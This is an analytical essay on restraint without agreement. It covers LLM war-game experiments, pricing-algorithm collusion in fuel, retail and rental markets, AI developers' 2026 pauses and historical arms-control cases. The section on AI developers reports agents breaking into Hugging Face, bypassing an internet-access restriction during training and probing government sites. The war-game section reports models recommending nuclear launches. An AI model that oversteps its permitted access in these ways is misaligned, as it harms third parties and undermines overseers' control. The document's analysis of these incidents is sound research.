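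In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in a situation where deterrence could play no part. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival had none, and launching them would win the game at once without any risk of retaliation. Alpha was losing in one version, level with its rival in another, and winning comfortably in the third, where it did not need to attack. Each model made the decision 30 times for each version in each of four languages.

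Four models, including GPT-5.2, launched every time in English, even when Alpha was winning. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when Alpha was winning or level, but it launched 90% of the time when Alpha was losing. The rival could not hit back and the game had no later rounds, so the threat of retaliation cannot explain Claude's restraint. Such restraint could protect states that are unable to deter an attack.

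The restraint was also fragile. When Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese, where it often wrote about the human cost of an attack. Rival states would often use different languages, so two delegates built on the same model might not show equal restraint.

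Touchent did not run a matching version in which the rival could retaliate, so it is unknown whether the models that launched every time would have responded to a threat.

### What role-play can show about real delegates

Role-play can show that a model can make a harmful choice, and it can measure the effect of changing one feature of a game. The overall rate of attacks is much less informative, because it depends on details that would differ in real use. Chupilkin's models fought in 42.5% to 100% of games, depending on a line or two of the instructions.

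The setting can also affect whether a model takes part. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when Touchent asked them directly about launching nuclear weapons, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. A delegate in real use might also refuse, or its developers might train it not to. In either case, the board game results would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

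Models may also behave differently if they recognize that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in 0.34% of cases. This suggests that the models rarely recognized the study's dilemmas as tests, although a model could do so without writing it down.

These simulations also leave out the other software, confidential documents and human supervisors that real delegates would work with. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. For now, language models are more likely to influence such decisions by preparing assessments and options.

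GPT-5.2 took part in several of these studies, as well as in a pricing experiment, so its behaviour can be compared across settings.

| Setting | Could the rival respond? | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Market with two sellers (Fish and colleagues) | Yes, in the next period | Kept prices high, with a price index of about 0.7 |
| Nuclear crisis without a deadline (Payne) | Yes, on the next turn | Reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 1 of 6 games |
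| Nuclear crisis with a deadline (Payne) | Only until the deadline | Reached that level in 8 of 8 games |
| One-off prisoner's dilemma (Cobben and colleagues) | No | Cooperated 59% of the time |
| Final round against a rival without nuclear weapons (Touchent) | No | Launched in every English run |

GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when its rival could respond and the interaction had no known end, and most aggressive when the rival could do nothing. The theory of repeated games predicts this pattern, but the settings also differed in their payoffs, their stories and how long the model reasoned before answering, and any of these differences could have produced it.

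None of the experiments described here tests the same models in a pricing game and a security game with matching payoffs, and none varies only whether the victim can retaliate. A small change to Chupilkin's game would isolate the effect of retaliation. After an attack, the game would continue with probability σ, allowing the victim to respond. Otherwise, the attacker would keep its advantage permanently. With the payoffs used earlier, even very patient players can in theory sustain restraint only if σ is above 0.5. If models attacked just as often at σ = 0.9 as at σ = 0.1, the threat of retaliation would not be restraining them.

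## Firms in practice: pricing software and technology races

Petrol stations, online shops and landlords already let software set their prices, so researchers can study its effect on competition outside the laboratory. These markets have most of the features needed for restraint. Companies racing to develop a new technology are more like rival states, because they can hide their work and a company that falls behind may never catch up.

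### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the data on to apps and websites for drivers. The rule also lets rival stations monitor each other almost perfectly. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how the software's spread affected competition.

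No public record shows which stations use the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. In a 2021 version of the study, they measured how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. The changes were modest, with the number of price changes typically rising from six a day to nine and the average response time falling from 64 minutes to 54. More than half of the adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017, just as the software was reaching the market. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the published version uses four measures, including how prices react to oil prices and local weather, and classes about 20% of stations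 as adopters.

Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so a simple comparison with other stations could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. Head offices often help their stations install new technology, and they have little reason to time the installation to suit conditions at one site. The table shows the results of the 2021 version.

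| Market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | None detectable |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | None detectable |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

On average, stations without competitors gained nothing measurable from the software, which suggests that it raised margins by weakening competition rather than by forecasting demand better. In the published version, the increase is similar, at almost 40%, in markets of two or three stations where all adopt. In an early working paper, Assad put the increase at 28%. The 38% figure rests on only about 100 markets where both stations adopted, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 66%.

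The increase took about a year to appear. Margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted and 1.2 cents higher in the next six, but neither increase was statistically significant at the usual level. After a year they were 3.9 cents higher. If the programs had failed to discover that lower prices would be more profitable, margins should have been high from the start and fallen as the programs learned. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned to collude. The delay might also have occurred because owners needed time to trust the software and stop overruling it.

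The stations' reactions support the first explanation. Once both stations had adopted pricing software, each became 18 percentage points more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with its own cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. After a year, undercutting had also become about 21 points less likely. Part of this pattern comes from the method, since faster responses were one of the signs used to identify adopters. But the method does not explain why the stations matched only price cuts more often, or why the change appeared only where both had adopted.

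This is the best field evidence that retaliation keeps prices high when software sets them. Speed alone cannot explain the high prices, because shortening a one-hour reaction lag by ten minutes barely changes the discount factor. The software more likely made retaliation reliable, since a program responds to every price cut, including those an owner might miss or hope were temporary. By analogy, an AI delegate might strengthen deterrence most where a rival had doubted that the state would respond.

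The stations also had far more chances than states do to make mistakes without serious consequences. At nine changes a day, each station could change its price about 3,300 times in the year before margins rose.

### Sellers with unequal speeds

Software can raise prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied the five largest online retailers of allergy medicine. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

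A slow seller charges more because it knows that a fast one will respond to whatever price it sets. Suppose two sellers each have a unit cost of $10, and each sells

17.5 − 2 × its own price + 1.5 × its rival's price

If the two sellers set prices at the same moment, each charges $15 and earns 50. Suppose instead that one can change its price every hour and the other only on Sundays. The slow seller can count on its rival to match part of any price increase, so its best price is $15.98. The fast seller then does best at $15.37. The slow seller earns 51.4 and the fast one 57.6, so both gain and their customers pay more.

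Neither seller in this example punishes or rewards the other. The fast seller chooses whichever price is most profitable at the time, and the slow one sets its price with that in mind. When Brown and MacKay fitted a fuller model to their data, they estimated that the retailers' technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. They add that such technology could make collusion less likely, because a return to normal competition is a milder punishment when normal competition is already profitable.

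A commitment to undercut a rival automatically can have the same effect. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of a retailer whose program always undercuts a rival by $3. In the market above, the rival would then do best to charge $18, because it will be $3 more expensive whatever price it sets. The retailer would sell at $15, the same price as before, so its customers would gain nothing.

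Assad and colleagues tested whether unequal speeds could explain the German results. If so, a station without software should have earned more once its rival adopted it, but its margins did not change significantly. Brown and MacKay think the German increase could come either from collusion or from two programs that each commit their owner to a fixed rule. They show that simple rules tied to a rival's price can sustain even the monopoly price without punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for Q-learning programs, and warns that a regulator who looks only for punishment can miss such high prices.

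Automatic pricing rules can also keep raising each other's prices. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million. Spending grows the same way in an arms race where each side needs more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends. An arms race differs in that states would have to pay for the weapons, whereas no customer had to buy the book.

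Like the slow retailer, a state could refrain from a build-up because it expects a faster rival to match it, even without any threat of punishment. This would require that the faster state could not use its speed for a first strike.

### Repricing on Amazon

On Amazon, many sellers may offer the same product, and most sales go to the offer Amazon features, usually the cheapest. Musolff, in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that repricing software at first made this competition fiercer. Sellers that started using it cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%. The simplest tools undercut the cheapest competitor until they reach a minimum price.

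The companies that sell these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly return to a high price to encourage competitors to follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, the competitors did follow, and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If one market went through both changes, its prices would end up roughly where they began. Musolff's model predicts that average prices would reach the monopoly level if sellers adopted resetting widely, but resetting was still rare in the data.

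Resetting determines which seller raises its price first, and that seller risks little because its rival can respond quickly. In one market for a running shoe, the two main sellers reacted to each other within about four minutes. A state that disarmed first, however, could be exposed for years.

The American Antitrust Institute (2025), which advocates stricter enforcement of competition law, argues that real pricing algorithms lower prices only briefly. Musolff's results fit that view in markets with few sellers. However, Zhao and Berman, in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), report that wider use of algorithms is associated with lower prices where shoppers find it hard to compare products. Their data cover nearly 2,400 product searches repeated on Amazon, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*.

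Their explanation is that sellers also bid against each other for advertising. If their programs learn to bid less, each seller's costs fall and some of the saving reaches customers. Bidding for the top ad position resembles an arms race more closely than pricing does, because much of what one seller spends only cancels out what another has spent. Restraint in advertising would be the closest market equivalent to mutual restraint between states. However, the link between algorithms and low prices is a correlation and does not prove that the sellers' programs learned to bid less.

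### Shared pricing services

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, a shared service coordinates competitors that never contact each other. Clark and Ershov cannot rule this out in Germany, because they do not know whether neighbouring stations bought their software from the same developer. They recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software to find out.

The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it had helped competing landlords coordinate rent increases by collecting their private data and using it to advise them. Sivachandran and Paleja present the case as an example of programs that learn to collude without communicating, but the alleged coordination went through one company. A settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage's software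 from using competitors' private data to set current rents.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, examined American rents from 2005 to 2019. Landlords with pricing software charged less than others in downturns and more in recoveries, so part of the software's effect was to make rents follow the market more closely. But the rents of landlords who used the same software were more consistent with joint profit maximization than with independent pricing. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year.

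Brazil's competition authority began investigating Aprix, which offers a similar service to fuel retailers, in 2021 after an anonymous complaint, and later reached a settlement, according to Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026). The settlement will probably guide the authority's future cases, according to the article, although Brazilians still disagree about whether pricing algorithms help firms collude.

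The Sling, a publication on competition policy, finds no obvious sharing of sensitive information among users of the Amazon tools, even though the makers advertise that their products "avoid price wars". Evidence from Amazon therefore bears on tacit collusion, while the RealPage case offers little evidence of how independent programs behave. Two rival states could in principle rely on a common adviser that saw both sides' secrets, but they would first have to agree on one and trust it. If they merely bought their delegates from the same company, that company might influence both.

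### An agreement to hold back technology

A new technology often stays hidden until it goes on sale. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition on diesel exhaust cleaning. The cleaning systems inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A larger AdBlue tank allows more thorough cleaning between refills, but it costs more and takes up more space.

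Between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers agreed at regular technical meetings on the size of AdBlue tanks, the distance a car could travel between refills and the expected consumption of AdBlue. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust much more thoroughly than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on limits to technical development.

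The carmakers had a clear reason to talk. A petrol station can read its rival's sign, but a carmaker may not see a competitor's new tank until years after the design work began, and then needs years to redesign its own cars. A company that held back without any assurance that its rivals would do the same could have ended up selling the dirtier car for a whole model generation.

The case does not prove that silent restraint would have failed. The companies' engineers already met for legitimate reasons, so talking was easy. Competition authorities also find explicit agreements far more easily than tacit ones, because people who meet leave records and may confess. Daimler revealed this agreement to the Commission and so avoided a fine of about €727 million. If other carmakers had silently held back in the same way, the authorities might never have brought a case.

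### AI developers in 2026

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems face a harder problem than the carmakers did, because a training run is easier to conceal than a car and some of the companies expect a lead in AI to bring lasting advantages. Several of these companies took or announced steps in 2026 that could look like mutual restraint.

| Step in 2026 | What it answered | Did it slow development? |
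|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy change, February | Competitors' progress | No, it weakened a promise to pause |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Incidents involving its own agents | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause of some training, August | Incidents involving its own models | Yes, in part |
| OpenAI's pledge on outside evaluators, September | Anthropic's pledge | Not by itself |
| The White House accord, September | A government initiative | Not by itself |

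Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If two companies follow such a rule, neither pauses when they are level, and one that is well ahead may pause, but only until the other catches up. The rule protects a company from being left behind, but it gives a rival little reason to hold back, because the company does not promise restraint in return.

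The pauses in August and September had a different cause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that had bypassed a restriction on internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it planned to release in October.

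Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Both companies were therefore holding back some work in the same summer. Each had its own accident to deal with, although an observer who saw only the dates might have concluded that they were responding to each other. OpenAI said it would resume the training it paused in September once it was confident of its additional safeguards, and that condition does not depend on what Anthropic does. A company that was matching its rival's restraint would slow down and speed up when the rival did. The clearest evidence of such matching would be a pause by a company that had suffered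 no accident.

One company's accident could still restrain the others if they took it as a warning about their own systems. Racing would then look more dangerous to everyone, which would move the contest from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. The companies would hold back because they feared the technology rather than retaliation.

The nearest thing to reciprocity came in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and pledged to do the same on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported.

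Here one company did respond to its rival's move, but both acted through public statements, so the coordination was not tacit. A company can also admit evaluators without slowing down. The pledges matter more for monitoring, because a rival now mostly has to take a company's word that it has paused, whereas an evaluator inside the company could confirm it. That would help sustain restraint only if evaluators were free to tell outsiders what they had seen.

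At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave language models a written ban on collusion, with no penalties for breaking it, the ban made little difference. The comparison is loose because companies care about their reputations in ways those models may not. But an accord without penalties relies heavily on companies' concern for their reputations.

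### What antitrust law permits

American law forbids agreements to fix prices, not high prices themselves, as the Martha's Vineyard residents found. *Learning to Charge More* describes *United States v. Topkins*, in which sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. Using software did not excuse them, because they had already agreed to fix prices. But Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions, even if the result was tacit collusion.

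The economists Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that retaliate against price cuts. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has suggested that firms accused of anticompetitive conduct might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute to it, and that developers might share liability. Restraint between states may require retaliation, so an AI delegate trained to pass a test like Clark and Ershov's might be a poor deterrent.

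For AI developers, the same distinction means that a company may pause on its own, announce the pause and even respond to a rival's pause with one of its own. A private agreement to slow down is legally much riskier, because it limits technical development as the carmakers' agreement did. Such an agreement may be unlawful even if its aim is worthy. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

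Cooperation on safety standards is easier to defend. The European Commission told the carmakers it had no objection to a standard AdBlue filler neck or to discussions about the quality of the fluid. Common rules for evaluators and auditors are closer to that kind of cooperation than a joint timetable for training or releasing models would be. Coordination on pace is therefore the legally riskiest of Amodei's three proposals, unless governments authorize or require it. Without government help, the main lawful way for competing developers to slow down is to watch and respond to each other, which is difficult when most of the work is hidden.

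## Restraint without agreement between states

Armies and governments have sometimes held back against a rival without any binding agreement. The table compares four such cases with two in which restraint failed.

| Case | What each side could see | Time to respond | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trench truces, from 1914 | Enemy fire, every day | Minutes or hours | Headquarters ordered raids |
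| Silence about Soviet pilots in Korea, 1950–53 | The other side's aircraft | Either side could speak out at any time | It outlasted the war |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Large tests, but not preparations | Two weeks for a first test | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92 | Announcements, but few of the warheads | Eight days | No formal end, and no treaty |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | Very little | About 17 years | A defector revealed the programme |
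| Anglo-German naval race, before 1914 | Ships under construction | One to three years | Britain outbuilt Germany |

In all of these cases, the rival would probably still have been able to respond after a single deviation. The cases are therefore useful evidence about visibility and speed, but not about restraint under the threat of a disabling first strike.

### Truces in the trenches

On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, opposing infantry often avoided killing each other. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented these truces in 1980, using diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions. *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, a chapter of Axelrod's 1984 book, draws on Ashworth's evidence to argue that the soldiers were cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The typical player was a battalion of about 1,000 men, facing the enemy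 across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Killing enemy soldiers improved a battalion's chances of surviving a later attack, but each side preferred quiet to steady casualties on both sides.

Some truces began at mealtimes. In November 1914, both armies brought up rations after dark, and the men fetching them grew careless because nobody fired. Others began in heavy rain and continued when the weather improved. Some units arranged truces openly, by shouting or signalling, but their commanders court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions. Silent truces lasted longer because a senior officer could not easily tell who was missing on purpose.

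Retaliation was quick and often harsher than the offence. One British officer wrote that his men rarely fired rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. Snipers also showed their accuracy by firing at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. Exchanges of fire usually died down, and Axelrod suggests this was partly because many shots missed. Suppose each hit provokes three grenades in reply, and one in five grenades hits its target. Each hit then leads to 0.6 further hits on average, so a quarrel that starts with one hit averages 2.5 hits in total.

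Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points out that sniping, shelling and reprisals continued during the truces without escalating. He thinks this fits poorly with Axelrod's view that both sides played tit for tat, copying the rival's last move. Good Authority, a political science site, rejects the prisoner's dilemma reading altogether, as Joanne Gowa did in a 1986 review. The dispute depends largely on whether a battalion gained anything by shooting first. If firing mostly drew return fire, soldiers had little reason to break the truce, and the threat of retaliation was less important in maintaining it.

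The truces also survived changes of partner, which ruined collusion between Q-learning programs. A new battalion took over about every eight days, and the departing soldiers explained the local understandings to their replacements. A government that updated its AI delegate could likewise pass on the old version's experience to the new one, if it wanted the restraint to continue.

Allied commanders wanted this restraint to end because they expected Germany to run out of men first, which made even equal losses a gain for their side. Their troops became skilled at pretending to fight. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land. British gunners in one sector fired at the same target at seven every evening, so punctually that German soldiers crawled out to watch the shell burst.

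Soldiers could no longer pretend to fight once headquarters ordered raids, in which parties of 10 to 200 men attacked the enemy's trenches, because it could check the result by counting prisoners or casualties. The British command introduced raids largely to show its French allies that it was doing its share, and apparently did not realize that they would destroy the truces. Headquarters also controlled the size of the reprisals, so retaliation no longer died down. The side that had been raided did not know when the next raid would come, and soldiers who had lost friends wanted revenge.

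The soldiers held back partly because their own lives were at risk. An AI delegate has no such stake, so the artillery may be a closer parallel. The gunners were less exposed to retaliation and cared less about the truces, so the infantry gave the artillery's observers treats to discourage them from calling in fire. If a delegate learned restraint that its principal opposed, the principal could inspect its records far more easily than a general could judge a rifleman's aim, and could then replace the delegate.

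### The secret air war over Korea

In the Korean War, American and Soviet pilots fought each other for more than two years, and neither government told the public. The Soviet MiG-15s flew from Chinese airfields in Manchuria, and US Air Force pilots first met MiG-15s in November 1950, according to *The Russians in MiG Alley* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. US intelligence soon knew who was flying them, and by early 1952 it had concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way, with Soviet pilots flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. The US government kept the Soviet role secret until it declassified the documents half a century later, according to Winter-Levy's *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019).

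The political scientist Austin Carson calls such silence "tacit collusion" in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). He argues that both governments feared a wider war and wanted to avoid public pressure for one. By hiding its pilots, the Soviet Union also signalled that it wanted to keep the fighting limited. The two governments colluded at the expense of their own publics, much as sellers collude at the expense of customers.

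They limited publicity and the spread of the war, but they still shot at each other. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), a set of reviews of Carson's later book, John Schuessler reports that 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel took part and that Soviet records claim 1,097 enemy aircraft shot down.

This restraint probably did not depend on retaliation. Exposing the Soviet pilots would have created the pressure for escalation that Washington wanted to avoid, so it had little to gain by exposing them. The situation resembled a stag hunt more than a price war. Schuessler sees a tension in Carson's theory. If a wider war was so obviously bad for everyone, it is hard to see why hawks had so much influence or why the rivals might have misread each other. Carson's explanation still fits both the outcome and the reasoning behind it in 12 of the 16 interventions in his book.

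This kind of restraint requires the rival to see everything while the public sees nothing, which is unusual. Winter-Levy notes that commercial satellites, smartphones and amateur investigators now expose many covert operations. Some operations are also too large to hide. Dan Reiter, another reviewer, gives the example of the army China needed to drive American forces out of North Korea.

### Three years without nuclear tests

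At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop testing nuclear weapons. This put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. Both countries then suspended tests from November 1958 to September 1961. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* says the governments agreed on the moratorium, while Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* calls it informal. Diplomats were negotiating a treaty in Geneva in the meantime, so the restraint was not purely tacit.

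The Americans who wanted to resume nuclear testing worked for the same government that had suspended it. In 1959, Time magazine reported that President Eisenhower had extended the suspension by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to continue research on compact weapons with less fallout. In the trenches of the First World War, by contrast, soldiers held back against their commanders' wishes.

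A state could hide its preparations for a large atmospheric test, though not the explosion itself. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, President Kennedy complained that it had done so "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). The United States responded within two weeks, but only with a small underground test. The Soviet Union set off a bomb of about 50 megatons in October, and the United States did not begin its own large test series in the Pacific until the following year. The reaction lag was therefore two weeks for a symbolic response and several months for a comparable one.

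Closer monitoring might have revealed the preparations. But Moscow feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its number of deliverable nuclear weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this kind of resistance to monitoring.

Despite the failure, public alarm about fallout helped produce a treaty in 1963 that banned all but underground tests. But the failure damaged trust for a long time. When Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to follow, many in the Reagan administration remembered 1961 and did not want to be fooled again. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months of the Soviet moratorium.

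*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) gives further reasons for the refusal. The United States was still modernizing its nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet programme had slowed. President Reagan said that the Soviet Union had finished its tests and that a joint halt would prevent America from catching up. Gorbachev also announced the moratorium publicly a day after writing to Reagan, which officials in Washington took as a sign of propaganda. A pause is weak evidence of good intentions when the initiator gives up little by pausing. The same problem would arise if an AI developer paused just after finishing a major training run.

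### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He did not make these steps conditional on a Soviet response. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar steps and took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further steps in January 1992. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time.

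These were the largest cuts in any of the cases here, but they owed little to the threat of retaliation. After an attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, Bush worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow had similar fears about tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Both governments also wanted to save money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. If each side would rather give up the weapons whatever the other does, the two are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

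The withdrawals were not tacit either, since an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person and Bush then telephoned him before speaking on television. Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the pledges were politically rather than legally binding and that neither side could verify them. Both could accept that uncertainty because they kept large strategic arsenals, which made a few hidden tactical weapons much less dangerous.

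Russia made a more recent pledge under less favourable conditions. When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, Russia had said it would respect the treaty's limits for at least another year. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Dmitry Stefanovich judged in March that Russia still seemed to be doing so to some extent. An earlier Russian pledge not to deploy intermediate-range missiles had already lapsed because it was not reciprocated, although he thinks it slowed the arms race in Europe while it lasted.

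### Hidden weapons and visible ships

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. His scientific advisers had concluded that the weapons acted slowly, worked unreliably and stored poorly. The United States destroyed its stocks, publicized their destruction and let the Soviet health minister visit a converted facility. Both countries signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972.

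The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The treaty had no inspectors. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Even then, Britain and the United States raised the matter with Gorbachev in private, partly to protect their other dealings with him. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

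The reaction lag was therefore about 17 years. In the earlier model, with a discount rate of 10% and payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for conflict, restraint survives a lag that long only if arming alone is worth less than about 3.4, so almost any advantage would tempt a state to cheat. The American renunciation also gave Moscow little reason to comply, because the United States had judged the weapons to be of little use and its decision did not depend on Soviet behaviour.

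American openness did not reassure the Soviet armed forces either. Bidgood and Revill cite a senior Russian academic who said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Observers can watch a state destroy one stockpile without learning whether it has another. A vaccine laboratory can also look much like a weapons laboratory, and data centres are ambiguous in the same way.

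Visibility alone is not enough to produce restraint, as the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 shows. Germany published its building plans as laws, and battleships took two or three years to build in plain view. In 1909, many in Britain feared that Germany was secretly building ahead of schedule, and the British government decided to build eight dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, instead of the four it had planned. In 1912, Winston Churchill, then the navy minister, warned that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. Germany enlarged its programme that year anyway, and later slowed down mainly because its army needed the money.

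Germany could therefore see that retaliation was coming, and Britain could afford it. But the two sides could not agree on a form of restraint that both preferred to the race. Britain wanted to stop while its fleet was much larger, and Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return. Game theorists call a situation deadlock when at least one side prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint. If mutual arming is worth 3 to that side and mutual restraint only 1, the threat of mutual arming cannot deter it from arming, no matter how patient it is or how quickly its rival responds.

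In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson suggested that arms races are often rooted in deadlock rather than in a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, better monitoring and faster responses would not end many of these races. The claim is hard to test because great powers have had few arms races with each other, and historians must infer each government's preferences partly from its actions.

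### Do great powers reciprocate?

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used records of diplomatic and military events to score how friendly or hostile the United States, the Soviet Union and China were towards each other over several decades. They then tested statistically whether one state's behaviour predicted another's. They found that the three powers reciprocated, which supports the premise that states respond to each other's moves.

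Reciprocity does not necessarily produce lasting restraint, because states return hostility as well as friendliness. The strength of the response also matters. If each side answers a change in the other's behaviour with one 40% as large, a friendly gesture worth 10 points brings 4 in return, then 1.6, then 0.64, and the effect soon disappears. A government that wants a lasting improvement has to keep making friendly gestures, even when it gets little back.

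Gorbachev, for example, renewed his test moratorium several times although the United States kept testing. Bidgood and Revill quote Goldstein and Freeman's view that the moratorium improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, US allies and a few Reagan officials. It also helped to revive talks on testing, and experts from the two sides met six times between July 1986 and July 1987. A programme that punished every failure to reciprocate would have ended the moratorium long before those meetings.

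The statistics come from event records, which depend on what journalists and governments make public and combine negotiated steps with silent ones. They can show that states responded to each other, but not that states could have done so without talking, as in tacit collusion.

### Bargaining through intrusions

Cyberspace is where rival states most resemble sellers that change their prices every day, because intrusions are constant and the victim can nearly always respond. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018) that this contact lets rivals work out what each will tolerate. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the result "agreed competition", in which states spy, steal and disrupt but stay below the level of an armed attack. The long record of intrusions that did not lead to war is consistent with their view.

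Critics doubt that the rivals have agreed on anything. Jason Healey warned in 2019 that frequent contact could lead each side to answer the other with bolder operations. The absence of war is also weak evidence of bargaining, since states may hold back only because cyberattacks are unreliable or bombs would work better.

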